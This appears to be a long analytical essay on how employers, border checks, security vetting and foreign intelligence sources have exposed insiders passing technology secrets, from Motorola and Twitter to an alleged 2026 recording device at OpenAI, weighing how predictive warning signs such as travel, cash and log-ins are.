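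The room had no camera, so OpenAI used other records to work out who had been there. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, although only executives and their assistants could reserve it. On 28 September he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. Someone compiled the device's firmware, its built-in software, that same day.

Chatbot records added to the evidence. Weeks earlier, Alfozan had allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. On their own, these questions would have looked like an attempt to book a room, and it is not clear whether OpenAI had noticed them before staff found the device. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom the complaint does not charge, to get help building an audio recorder with an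 encrypted memory card, and then a second and third unit.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and where it came from, and had identified a specific employee before referring the matter to the FBI. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the statement, which does not explain what the models did. They may have analysed the firmware or searched the office's records, which could have saved investigators a lot of time. But the reported evidence consists mostly of footage, logs and physical objects that people could also have examined. Because OpenAI sells these models, independent evidence of their contribution would be more convincing than the company's own statement.

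By 5 October the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1:20 that afternoon. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board of the same make. They removed the board, and he collected the bag from lost property the next day. He then sent the company a list of items he said someone had stolen from the bag, which included a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses but not the board.

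The new camera greatly strengthened the case. Walking past a conference room ten times in a month is normal, but few people have a reason to look behind its television. OpenAI has not published the date of its referral, so it is unclear whether the camera was the company's idea or the FBI's.

On 8 October, prosecutors asked the court to seal the case. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that prosecutors argued he might flee if he learned of the charge. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

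OpenAI copied the device's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files, so at first nobody could show that the device had captured a conversation. The company also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors made broader accusations. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that they accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports an allegation that he recorded dozens of meetings. If any of this happened before 28 September, he went undetected for longer than the two days between the recorder's planting and discovery.

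### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan over WhatsApp in 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, the royal wrote in May that Saudi Arabia needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100". Prosecutors told the court that he had also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

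After the arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help get him released. Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had bought tickets for his wife and baby son, and that a Saudi military official then booked them on an earlier flight. They left the day after the arrest.

Alfozan's lawyers said that the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site relaying The Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that they argued he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. They also said the couple planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he had an interview for American citizenship the following month.

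The job offer is the most suspicious of these contacts, because a Saudi AI venture could benefit from knowing OpenAI's plans. But trying to hire an engineer is legal, and the reported messages don't show anyone asking him to record his employer. The consulate's offer is weaker evidence, because consulates often help jailed citizens. In October Constantin noted that prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign government directed him. The later allegation that he was affiliated with the Saudi government goes further, but it doesn't show that the government ordered the recording.

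He is charged only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he stole a trade secret or acted for a foreign state, so a conviction would not show whether he was a state-recruited insider.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on 19 October. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports a trial date of 20 January. On 24 November Tse allowed him to leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong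 to assume their investigation was complete.

That admission is hard to reconcile with the accusations about Dropbox and the photographs. Prosecutors may have meant only that the files were confidential, which is not enough to make them trade secrets.

### What the companies could do alone

The table compares the three cases. The entries for the Iran case and for Alfozan rest on allegations.

| | Ding | Engineers in the Iran case | Alfozan |
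|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outside tip about his presentation | Google's detection of file transfers, as far as is public | Staff found the recorder |
| Detection lag | 19 months | Not public | Two days for the recorder, unknown for any earlier copying |
| What the company found | Old uploads and footage of the badge scans | File transfers | Recorder, office footage and a second board |
| What needed the government | Searches of his home and private accounts | Probably evidence from private devices | Arrest before his flight |
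| From trigger to government action | Nine days to the search | About 30 months to the charges | Nine days to the arrest |

Once Google and OpenAI knew whom to look at, they reconstructed within days what the suspect had done on company networks and premises. They had much less power to investigate beyond the office. Ding had put the stolen files in accounts on Google's cloud service, but the FBI still obtained a warrant to search them. A developer whose employee used another company's service might see a record of the upload but nothing the employee did with the files afterward.

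Neither company could stop a suspect from boarding a plane. Google waited about a week after the tip to call the FBI. During that week, it suspended Ding's access and sent security staff to his home for his laptop and phone, which gave him plenty of warning. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight. OpenAI kept Alfozan in his job until the FBI arrested him, three days before his flight. Keeping him on gave him less reason to run, but it left a suspected spy inside the company for more than a week.

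The much shorter lag at OpenAI is only weak evidence that its security was better than Google's, because a colleague can find a recorder that stays behind the television but has nothing to notice when someone copies a file and leaves the original in place.

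## Do travel, money and border checks reveal insiders?

Ding and Alfozan both had one-way tickets out of the United States when the FBI acted, but their employers already suspected them. In most public cases, a sudden trip or an odd payment supports an existing suspicion. The clearest exception is a 2007 airport search in Chicago, which caught an engineer whose employer had apparently noticed nothing.

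### Hanjuan Jin at O'Hare

Jin had been a software engineer at Motorola, the American telecoms company, since 1998. In February 2006 she went on medical leave and, without telling Motorola, looked for a job at Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed telecoms technology for the Chinese military. She worked on its military projects in China from November 2006 to February 2007, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Woman Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (2012).

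She flew back to the United States on 15 February and became an American citizen five days later. On 22 February she reserved a one-way ticket to China for the 28th, and the next day she told Motorola she was ready to return to work. Her supervisor gave her nothing to do on her first day back, 26 February. She opened more than 200 technical documents between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., returned at about 9 p.m. to download more, and left with papers after midnight. On the 27th she sent her manager an email that seemed to volunteer for a layoff, then came back at 10 p.m. to download more documents.

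Customs officers stopped her at O'Hare airport on 28 February in what the FBI called a random search (Claburn, 2008, *Random Search Stops $600 Million In Trade Secrets Bound For China*). She declared $10,000 in cash, but the officers found about $30,000, in six envelopes of $5,000 each. They then searched her luggage more thoroughly and found confidential company papers, a laptop, a thumb drive, four external hard drives, 29 recordable discs and a videotape. She was also carrying Chinese military documents, many marked secret. Counts of the Motorola documents range from more than 1,000 to more than 2,000.

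The officers were lucky that they picked Jin and that she understated the cash. According to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), travellers may take any amount of money out of the United States but must declare anything over $10,000, and officers routinely make random currency checks on people arriving and leaving. The officers might not have looked further if Jin had declared the full amount, and they would have found much less in her luggage if she had uploaded the files instead of packing them.

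An early CERT study also called the search random, in what appears to be a summary of the same case without names. The officers may have had an undisclosed tip, but they let Jin go that day, keeping the documents and computer equipment, and stopped her again on 1 March, when she had another one-way ticket to Beijing. Her release makes a tip less likely, although the officers may have lacked the evidence to arrest her.

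The search came two days after the first recorded downloads, and the documents in Jin's luggage never left the country. Claburn reported that they were worth an estimated $600 million, but the trial judge noted that they described 2G technology that would probably soon go out of use. However, Posner (2013) wrote in *United States v. Jin*, the ruling that upheld her conviction, that the system they described, iDEN, still had about 20 million customers in 22 countries.

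In February 2012, after a trial without a jury, Judge Ruben Castillo convicted Jin on three counts of stealing trade secrets and acquitted her on three counts of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Woman Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets From Motorola* (2012). Courthouse News' *Stealing Secrets Didn't Betray U.S. for China* quotes his finding that there was "no evidence that Jin was asked or directed to take the trade secrets", so she is best described as a self-starting insider. Castillo sentenced her to four years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Posner explains that Castillo thought she was guilty of economic espionage, but not beyond reasonable doubt, and took it into account in sentencing, where a lower standard of proof applies.

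Motorola could have seen some of the warning signs. An engineer with no assignments, back from a year's leave, was downloading documents late at night, and the company had the network records and camera footage. None of these accounts mentions an alert or a review before the airport search. Motorola could not see the ticket, the cash or the job in China, any of which would have made the downloads look much more serious.

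### Searches that came too late

Sixing Liu worked on military navigation systems for a New Jersey division of L-3 Communications, an American defence contractor. In November 2010 he told a colleague he was going on holiday to Chicago, then flew to Shanghai. In *United States of America v. Sixing Liu*, FBI agent Lenches-Marrero (2011) reports that customs officers selected him for a second inspection when he landed at Newark on 29 November. He told them twice that he had only been visiting family. They found a pass marked "VIP" for a technology conference in his luggage, and he said the conference was small and informal.

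The conference's website listed Liu as a speaker and co-chair, named his employer, and described Chinese government bodies as organisers and sponsors. A court-authorised search of his personal laptop found hundreds of company documents, although L-3 had never allowed him to take work out of the building. He was sentenced to five years and ten months, according to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. The complaint does not show that a state recruited him.

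The inspection is the earliest sign in the complaint that anyone suspected Liu, but Lenches-Marrero does not explain why officers chose him, and she notes that she left out some facts. Even if the inspection prompted the investigation, the laptop had already been to China and back. L-3 might have found out about the conference sooner by searching the web for its own name, depending on when the organisers posted the programme.

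The case of Yu Long, an engineer at the research centre of the American aerospace company United Technologies, comes closer to state recruitment. He wanted to move to China and was in contact with several state-run institutions there. In December 2013 a director and a recruiter at one of them, the Shenyang Institute of Automation, asked him for documents from his job, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*. On 24 December he emailed several documents, including the cover page of an export-controlled presentation. He left the company in May 2014, joined the institute in June and took a company hard drive with him.

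Border officers searched Long twice. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that in August 2014, officers at JFK airport in New York found an application to a state-controlled aviation research centre, registration papers for a new Chinese company and $10,000 in undeclared cash. If he had exactly $10,000, he did not have to declare it. In November, when he changed planes at Newark on his way to China, officers found restricted Rolls-Royce documents in his checked luggage. His former employer's records showed that he had printed them at work. The FBI arrested him two days later, and he pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an organisation or person acting for one.

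The investigation may have started before either search. South China Morning Post's *Chinese man charged with trying to take US military information to China* cites an unnamed source who dated it to May 2014, when Long left the company. If the source is right, the cash and the job application corroborated an existing suspicion, and detection took about five months from the December email. If the August search started the investigation, detection took nearly eight months, and the hard drive had already reached China. In either case, his employer could have noticed when he left that he had not returned the drive.

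Payments can also come to light late, as Ji Chaoqun's did after the FBI had read his handler's messages. Officers reportedly found cash on the GE engineer when he returned from Nanjing, which may be another exception, but nobody has confirmed that the cash started the case.

### What cleared employees have to report

Employees with security clearances at American contractors must report many of the things that Jin and Liu hid. More than a million such employees work at 12,000 sites, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Before a private trip abroad, they must submit an itinerary and get approval, and they must report any change of plan within five business days of returning, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence. A list of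 what to report from FISWG, a group of industrial security officers, also includes foreign contacts, bank accounts, property and businesses, as well as bankruptcy and unexplained changes in finances. The exact duties depend on the level of clearance.

Besides what employees disclose, the government also uses continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check records about them and alert security staff to anything that needs a review. The main sources are criminal records, suspicious financial transactions, counterterrorism databases, international travel and credit reports, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that the programme covers about 948,000 contractor employees.

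Continuous vetting has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations, which took place every six or ten years under the 2017 rules, depending on the clearance. In May 2026 DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' employees would no longer need reinvestigations. These employees now update a questionnaire every five years instead. The main advantage of continuous vetting is speed. An official told Inside Defense that an alert about one person with suspected terrorist ties arrived eight years before the next scheduled reinvestigation. But the Department of Energy now reinvestigates people only after an alert, according to minutes published by NISPPAC (2026), a committee on contractor security. A recruited insider who triggers no alert may therefore get less scrutiny than before.

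### What the alerts find

Most of the alerts concern debt and crime. Among the roughly 55,600 that ClearanceJobs broke down by type in 2019, 55% were about finances, 26% about criminal conduct and 17% about alcohol or drugs. Only 183, or about 0.3%, concerned allegiance to the United States, and foreign influence was not among the categories listed. In 2021, officials were still planning to add foreign travel to the checks, so the current mix may be different. Foreign friendships are harder to check than trips because they often leave no record. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2022) explains that the alerts do not pick up foreign relatives or overseas connections, which applicants disclose on their original forms.

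Financial alerts are still relevant to spying, since a recruiter may look for someone in debt, but most people in debt never meet a recruiter. According to Jamison, NISPPAC members heard in September 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter. Reviewers rated 2% of them, about 10,000, as high risk, and that rating covers any security concern, not only espionage.

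Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, cites an official rate of about 1.13 new alerts needing review per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would have about 57 alerts to review a quarter, or 226 a year. The government is already struggling to keep up. The number of alert cases awaiting an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reforms.

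### How well do these signs predict espionage?

*A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a study by Camp and Williams for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a financial motive in seven of ten spy cases from 1941 to 2001. One of the spies, Glenn Souther, was a Navy photographer who worked for the Soviet Union. He gave friends and family expensive presents, made suspicious trips abroad and worked strange hours, but none of his colleagues reported him. His former wife reported his spying in 1982, but investigators dismissed what she said.

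The study helps explain why people spy, but it cannot show how well money or travel would identify a spy. The researchers worked with counterintelligence professionals to choose cases that illustrated a range of lessons, and did not compare the spies with innocent colleagues. If seven in ten of those colleagues also wanted more money, the motive would not distinguish the spies from them. Spies who want money may also show no visible sign of receiving it, since they can save it or use it to pay off a debt. A better test would take the records of a large workforce at one date, count everyone with a given sign, and see how many later turned out to be spies. Even this test would count undiscovered spies as innocent.

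### Foreign trips and share payouts

These signs are probably even less useful in a technology firm, where many employees have family abroad, travel to conferences and receive shares as part of their pay. The table applies invented rates to the earlier example of a firm with two recruited insiders among 5,000 employees.

| Sign in the past year | Recruited employees who show it | Innocent employees who show it | Innocent people flagged |
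|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign trip | 90% | 50% | 2,499 |
| Close relatives abroad | 60% | 40% | 1,999 |
| A large bank deposit | 50% | 40% | 1,999 |
| A log-in from a country the employee had not disclosed | 20% | 1% | 50 |

Combining the first three signs does not help much. If they are independent, about 400 innocent employees show all three (4,998 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), compared with an average of 0.54 recruited ones (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). In practice the signs overlap, because people with relatives abroad travel to see them, so more innocent employees would probably show all three. Many of them would also share a national origin, which adds to the risk of discrimination.

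Deposits may be an even weaker sign than the table suggests, because the known payments are often small. The GE engineer and Honeywell's Arthur Gau each received $5,000 or less for their talks in Nanjing. Honest engineers who sell shares may deposit many times as much, so a search for unusually large deposits could flag them and miss recruited insiders.

Outside ventures are a better sign of an insider if employees normally have to declare them, but a declaration can reassure an employer too easily, as Xiaoqing Zheng's did at GE. Jin kept her job at Sun Kaisens secret, and later told agents that she had also worked for a Chicago-area competitor while employed at Motorola. Hiding an outside job is more suspicious than reporting it, although many people hide one only because they fear their manager will object.

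### What an employer can check itself

A company can detect, without help from a bank or border agency, that an employee's account has logged in from a country he never mentioned, or that his badge and laptop are in different places, as Ding's were. It can also search company registers and conference programmes for undeclared work. These checks can reveal a conflict between what the employee told the company and what he did, which is usually more suspicious than a foreign connection alone.

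A travel-reporting rule makes conflicts between an employee's stated travel and her log-ins easier to interpret. If an engineer can register a trip to Shanghai in two minutes without any penalty, a log-in from Shanghai when she was supposedly on holiday in Chicago needs an explanation. Without the rule, it may only mean that nobody asked where she was going. The rule should cover every destination, partly because foreign services also recruit people in friendly countries.

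Even employees with clearances often fail to report what they should. According to ClearanceJobs' *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders*, contractors' employees had not reported the matters behind 8,000 of about 19,000 alerts in part of 2021. Most of the alerts concerned crime or money, so people may be more willing to report a holiday. Still, a technology firm should expect many innocent omissions, since they are common even among cleared staff, whose jobs can depend on reporting.

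Log-in checks also miss employees who don't use their work accounts while abroad. In the table, four out of five recruited employees never log in from an undisclosed country, and Liu might well have been among them. L-3 had never issued him a laptop, and he carried the files on his own laptop. Customs officers at Newark could inspect his luggage, but L-3 could not have done so even if it had known about the trip. Likewise, a bank that notices a suspicious payment will report it to the government, not to the customer's employer.

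## What has come from defectors, secret sources and allied governments?

People inside the foreign intelligence service that recruited an engineer can expose him even if he declares his cash at the airport and opens only the files he works on, leaving customs officers and security software very little to find. The service has to read his documents, approve his payments and send someone to meet him, and anyone who does this work may talk to another government. They may do so as defectors, who leave the service, or as agents in place, who stay in their jobs and report secretly, sometimes for years.

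A defector or secret source may not know the insider's name. Intelligence services use codenames for recruits and limit who can learn their identities, so a source may be able to describe only the documents that arrived or the city where an officer collected them. Investigators then have to identify the insider from these clues, usually using the employer's records.

Suppose a source reports that a foreign service has three design documents from a company with 5,000 employees, and that its officer collected them in Vienna in the first week of May. According to the company's logs, 120 people opened all three. If one of them is the insider and 2% of the other 119 were in Austria that week, travel records leave the insider and an average of 2.4 innocent people. Each remaining suspect then has about a 30% chance of being guilty, compared with 3% after a single software alert in the earlier example.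 If the source also reports a second meeting abroad, and each remaining innocent suspect has a 2% chance of matching it, a suspect who matches both meetings has about a 95% chance of being guilty.

The clue works well because investigators already know that someone took the documents. But it depends on the source's memory and the company's record-keeping, and logs from the right month may no longer exist. The travel of colleagues who go to the same trade fairs could also match both meetings.

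Sometimes a clue fits the wrong person. In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy inside American intelligence and became convinced that he was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. In 2000 a former KGB officer sold the FBI a file that included a recording of the spy's voice. Agents expected to hear Kelley but recognised Robert Hanssen, an FBI colleague. Neither man worked for a technology company, but a firm that dismissed someone based on a partial description could easily make the same mistake.

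### William Bell and James Harper

In the late 1970s William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, was short of money after a divorce. He became friends with a neighbour, Marian Zacharski, who worked for both a Polish machinery company and Polish intelligence. Bell photographed secret documents on radar and missiles for Zacharski, delivered film to Polish officers in Europe and received about $110,000.

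A Polish source exposed the operation. FBI agents questioned Bell in June 1981, about three years after he had begun passing secrets. He confessed and wore a hidden recorder to a meeting with Zacharski, whom the FBI then arrested. It is not clear how much the source knew about Bell. Zacharski's name alone might have been enough to lead agents to Bell, because they could then have watched whom Zacharski met. The CIA estimated that Bell's documents would save the Soviet bloc hundreds of millions of dollars in research.

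James Harper, an engineer in Silicon Valley, sold Poland documents he got from Ruby Schuler, whom he later married. Schuler was the insider, a secretary at Systems Control, a Palo Alto company that did missile-defence research for the US Army. According to the FBI, Harper took about 100 pounds of documents to Warsaw in 1980 and received $100,000.

A source with access to Polish intelligence told the Americans that the Poles had obtained missile research and that KGB experts had flown to Warsaw to examine it. This pointed to a set of documents but not directly to Harper. In 1981, he had a lawyer approach the CIA, without naming him, to offer information in exchange for immunity. Details in the offer made it much easier for the FBI to identify him, though the source's information might eventually have been enough. Agents arrested him in October 1983, a few months after Schuler died.

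### Farewell

Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French codenamed Farewell, worked in the part of the KGB that collected Western science and technology. From 1981 he gave French counterintelligence about 4,000 documents. Gus Weiss, a White House adviser who worked on the American response, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that the documents named more than 200 KGB officers posted to the West and contained more than 100 leads to people those officers had recruited.

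Washington depended on France for all of this. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981. Mitterrand had recently brought Communists into his government, so he had a political reason to show he was a reliable ally. If relations had been worse, American companies might have gone on losing designs to people whose activities France already had on file.

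According to histories of the affair, Farewell exposed Manfred Rotsch, a senior engineer at the West German aircraft maker MBB. Police arrested Rotsch in 1984, roughly 30 years after he started working for the KGB. By those accounts, Soviet intelligence recruited him before he moved to West Germany, which makes him closer to a state-placed worker than to an engineer recruited at his firm.

The American government also used the documents in ways that did not involve arrests. Weiss described a programme that let flawed designs and components reach Soviet buyers. Such a programme works only if the Soviet collection network keeps operating, which does not help a company whose real designs are leaving through it.

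### The letter in Chi Mak's house

One arrest can expose another insider even if the first suspect says nothing. Chi Mak was an engineer at Power Paragon, a California company that developed quiet electric propulsion for Navy ships. The FBI watched him for more than a year and arrested him in October 2005, as his brother was about to fly to China with an encrypted disk. A jury convicted Mak of conspiring to export controlled technology and acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, and he received more than 24 years in prison.

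Agents who searched Mak's house found an address book that listed Greg Chung, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle for Rockwell and then Boeing. They also found a 1987 letter to Chung in which a Chinese aviation official suggested that he use Mak to pass information to China. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's 2011 ruling in Chung's case, agents then searched his rubbish and found technical papers hidden between newspapers. In September 2006 they searched his home and found more than 300,000 pages of company documents.

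Chung's correspondence with people in China went back to 1979. If he began spying then, he continued for about 26 years before the search of Mak's house. He may have offered his help before anyone asked, because in one of his earliest known letters he told a professor in Harbin that he wanted to contribute to China's modernisation. Chinese officials later sent him lists of questions. A judge convicted him of economic espionage and of acting as a Chinese agent, and sentenced him to 15 years and eight months.

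The letter named Chung, connected him with a Chinese official and proposed a route for the material. But it had been in Mak's house for up to 18 years, and nobody could have read it without first suspecting Mak. Boeing had no way of obtaining it. The company did have Chung's work records for the whole period, although searching paper archives from the 1980s would have been a much bigger job than reviewing modern access logs.

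### The warning to Twitter

The Twitter case is probably the best example of a government warning a software company about a state-recruited insider. Two employees gave Saudi Arabia information about users, some of whom criticised the royal family from anonymous accounts. Their alleged recruiter was Bader al-Asaker, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. He met Asaker in 2014, when a Saudi delegation toured the company's San Francisco office. That December Asaker gave him an expensive watch in London. Within about a week Abouammo was looking up the email address behind a prominent critic's account. According to the evidence at his trial, two payments of $100,000 went to a Lebanese bank account in his father's name. He left Twitter in May 2015.

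Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter running, had access to user data but didn't need it for his job. Prosecutors say he met Asaker in Washington in May 2015 and began collecting data soon after he returned. Between 21 May and 18 November, he allegedly opened the records of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 accounts that Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests about. The records could contain phone numbers, email addresses and internet addresses, which can help a government identify someone and find out where he lives.

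The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter's executives first learned of the problem at the end of 2015, when Western intelligence officials told them the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. The officials' source is not public. It could have been an intercepted message, an informant or surveillance of Asaker, but in each case Twitter could not have checked the claim independently.

Twitter questioned Alzabarah on 2 December. According to the criminal complaint, he said he had looked at the data out of curiosity. The company took his laptop, put him on leave and escorted him from the building. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email on the way. He has never stood trial, so the charges against him are unproven.

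Twitter ended his access at once, which was its most urgent responsibility to its users. Doing so also alerted him that he was under suspicion while he was still free to leave. Twitter had found no proof in its own investigation that he had given the data to the Saudi government, according to The New York Times. About a week later, it warned several dozen users that a state might have targeted their accounts, but did not mention an employee.

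The government's warning came about six months after Alzabarah's first alleged search. Twitter had logged his searches, and an alert for engineers who opened many accounts without a work reason might well have caught them sooner. A stricter system would have refused him access. The tip was valuable partly because Twitter had no working control of this kind.

FBI agents first interviewed Abouammo in October 2018, almost four years after he began looking up accounts. During the interview, he created a false invoice to explain one of the payments. How he first came to the FBI's attention is not public, though the investigation of Alzabarah is the most obvious possibility. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia and money laundering, and acquitted him on five. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison. He later challenged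 the false-invoice count because he had created the invoice in Seattle but stood trial in California.

In 2022, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, made allegations to American regulators and the Senate. He said the Indian government had forced the company to employ its agents. He also said that shortly before Twitter dismissed him that January, the FBI had told the company that at least one Chinese intelligence agent was on its payroll. According to Zatko, Twitter kept too few records of what employees did with user data to find such agents itself.

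Twitter called Zatko's complaint inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. He had a grievance, but he also knew the company's security firsthand, and his description of its weak controls fits what happened in 2015. His claims about Indian and Chinese agents are harder to assess and remain allegations.

### Offers that a foreign government passed on

Elliott Doxer worked in Akamai's finance department in Massachusetts. In June 2006 he emailed a foreign consulate in Boston and offered whatever information he could get. The foreign government, which had not recruited him, told the American authorities about the offer. The Department of Justice did not name the country, but press reports identified it as Israel.

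In September 2007 an FBI agent posing as one of that country's intelligence officers contacted Doxer. Over the next 18 months, Doxer visited an agreed hiding place at least 62 times to leave material or check for messages. He handed over customer lists, contracts and details about employees, but only the FBI collected them, so no foreign government received the documents. He pleaded guilty to economic espionage and received six months in prison and six months of home confinement.

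Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who also acted on his own initiative, made a similar mistake when he offered submarine reactor secrets to Brazil. He mailed a sample in April 2020, and the FBI received the package that December. He worked for the government, not a technology company, but his case suggests that even a clear-cut tip from an ally can take months to arrive.

Doxer and Toebbe both offered secrets to countries that had more to gain from good relations with Washington than from the material. Governments that recruit insiders have already decided that they value the material more, so they will not report their own recruits. Allied tips like these are therefore much better at catching people who volunteer to a country friendly to the United States than at catching state-recruited insiders. A third country with a source inside the recruiter's intelligence service, as France had with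 Farewell, can help catch both.

### Cases in Sweden and the Netherlands

In February 2019 Swedish police arrested a consultant who had worked for Volvo Cars and the truck maker Scania. He was in a Stockholm restaurant with a Russian diplomat, whom prosecutors described as an intelligence officer, and had just received 27,800 kronor, about $3,000. Prosecutors said he had copied material to USB drives and photographed his screen to avoid leaving a record. In 2021 a Gothenburg court sentenced him to three years in prison for spying for Russia.

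The Swedish Security Service does not appear to have disclosed its first lead. The arrest during a meeting suggests that officers were already following at least one of the men. They may well have been following the Russian, since counterintelligence services routinely watch embassy staff whom they suspect of spying. Watching a handler can lead investigators to an insider whom nobody at his company suspects, but this would not work if the handler stayed in Moscow and sent encrypted messages.

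In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for breaking sanctions. He had worked for ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and for the chipmaker NXP, and had shared technical information with someone in Russia. The conviction does not establish that Russian intelligence recruited him, which makes the contact difficult to classify.

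The Dutch government had also barred him from the country for 20 years on national-security grounds. That suggests an intelligence service was involved, but the service may have supplied the first lead or helped only after someone else raised the alarm.

### The allegation about Alice Huang

In the most prominent recent allegation, American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was working for China's Ministry of State Security while she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). She ran Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia's AI chips. Prosecutors have not charged her, and China's foreign ministry calls the claim "baseless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports*). Even if the allegation is true, she was not an insider at Nvidia, because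 she worked for one of its customers.

Officials were reportedly investigating whether she had steered restricted chips to China when their surveillance of her revealed the relationship, according to a summary of The New York Times' reporting in *'Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot'* (2026). Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, writes instead that intelligence officials were reportedly interested in her mostly because of her apparent closeness to the chief executive. Both accounts could be true at different stages, but they differ on whether the government discovered the relationship by accident or was already looking for that kind of risk.

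TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang was* reported that the surveillance had lasted at least a year by November 2026. It also reported that, according to a memo to policymakers, the ministry had recruited her to learn about American chips and possibly to influence Nvidia's chief. Stanciuc reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said agencies had picked up communications involving her under Section 702. That law lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without an individual warrant for each target, and no private company has a comparable power.

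Officials have since described the evidence with very different levels of confidence. Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026) quotes The New York Times' judgement that the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had "broadly confirmed" ties between Huang and Chinese intelligence. But when asked about her links to the ministry, Ratcliffe answered that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with it. That requirement would apply to more than a billion people, so his answer is little evidence about Huang in particular.

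The next day the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said, "I don't even know that she is a spy", and warned against assuming it, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* first reported that the Justice Department is nevertheless investigating her for possible foreign-agent offences, separately from the export inquiry. Blanche may have been applying a prosecutor's standard of proof, while intelligence analysts can reach a conclusion on evidence too weak to persuade a jury.

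The most specific public claim is that she had been in contact with an officer of the ministry since at least spring 2025. Inquisitr reports that intelligence officials told congressional staff this in November and added that they had no evidence that the ministry told her to begin the affair. Contact alone does not show what she agreed to do. Surveillance also mostly reveals contacts that take place after it starts, so spring 2025 may only be when the government began to see them.

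Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the two met in 2023 and had a sexual relationship from the second half of 2024 until earlier in 2026. According to Inquisitr, he told senators that he had not thought she was a spy and had not given her confidential Nvidia information, but admitted that he had left his devices with her. Nvidia's board said it had found no reason to believe company secrets were compromised. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

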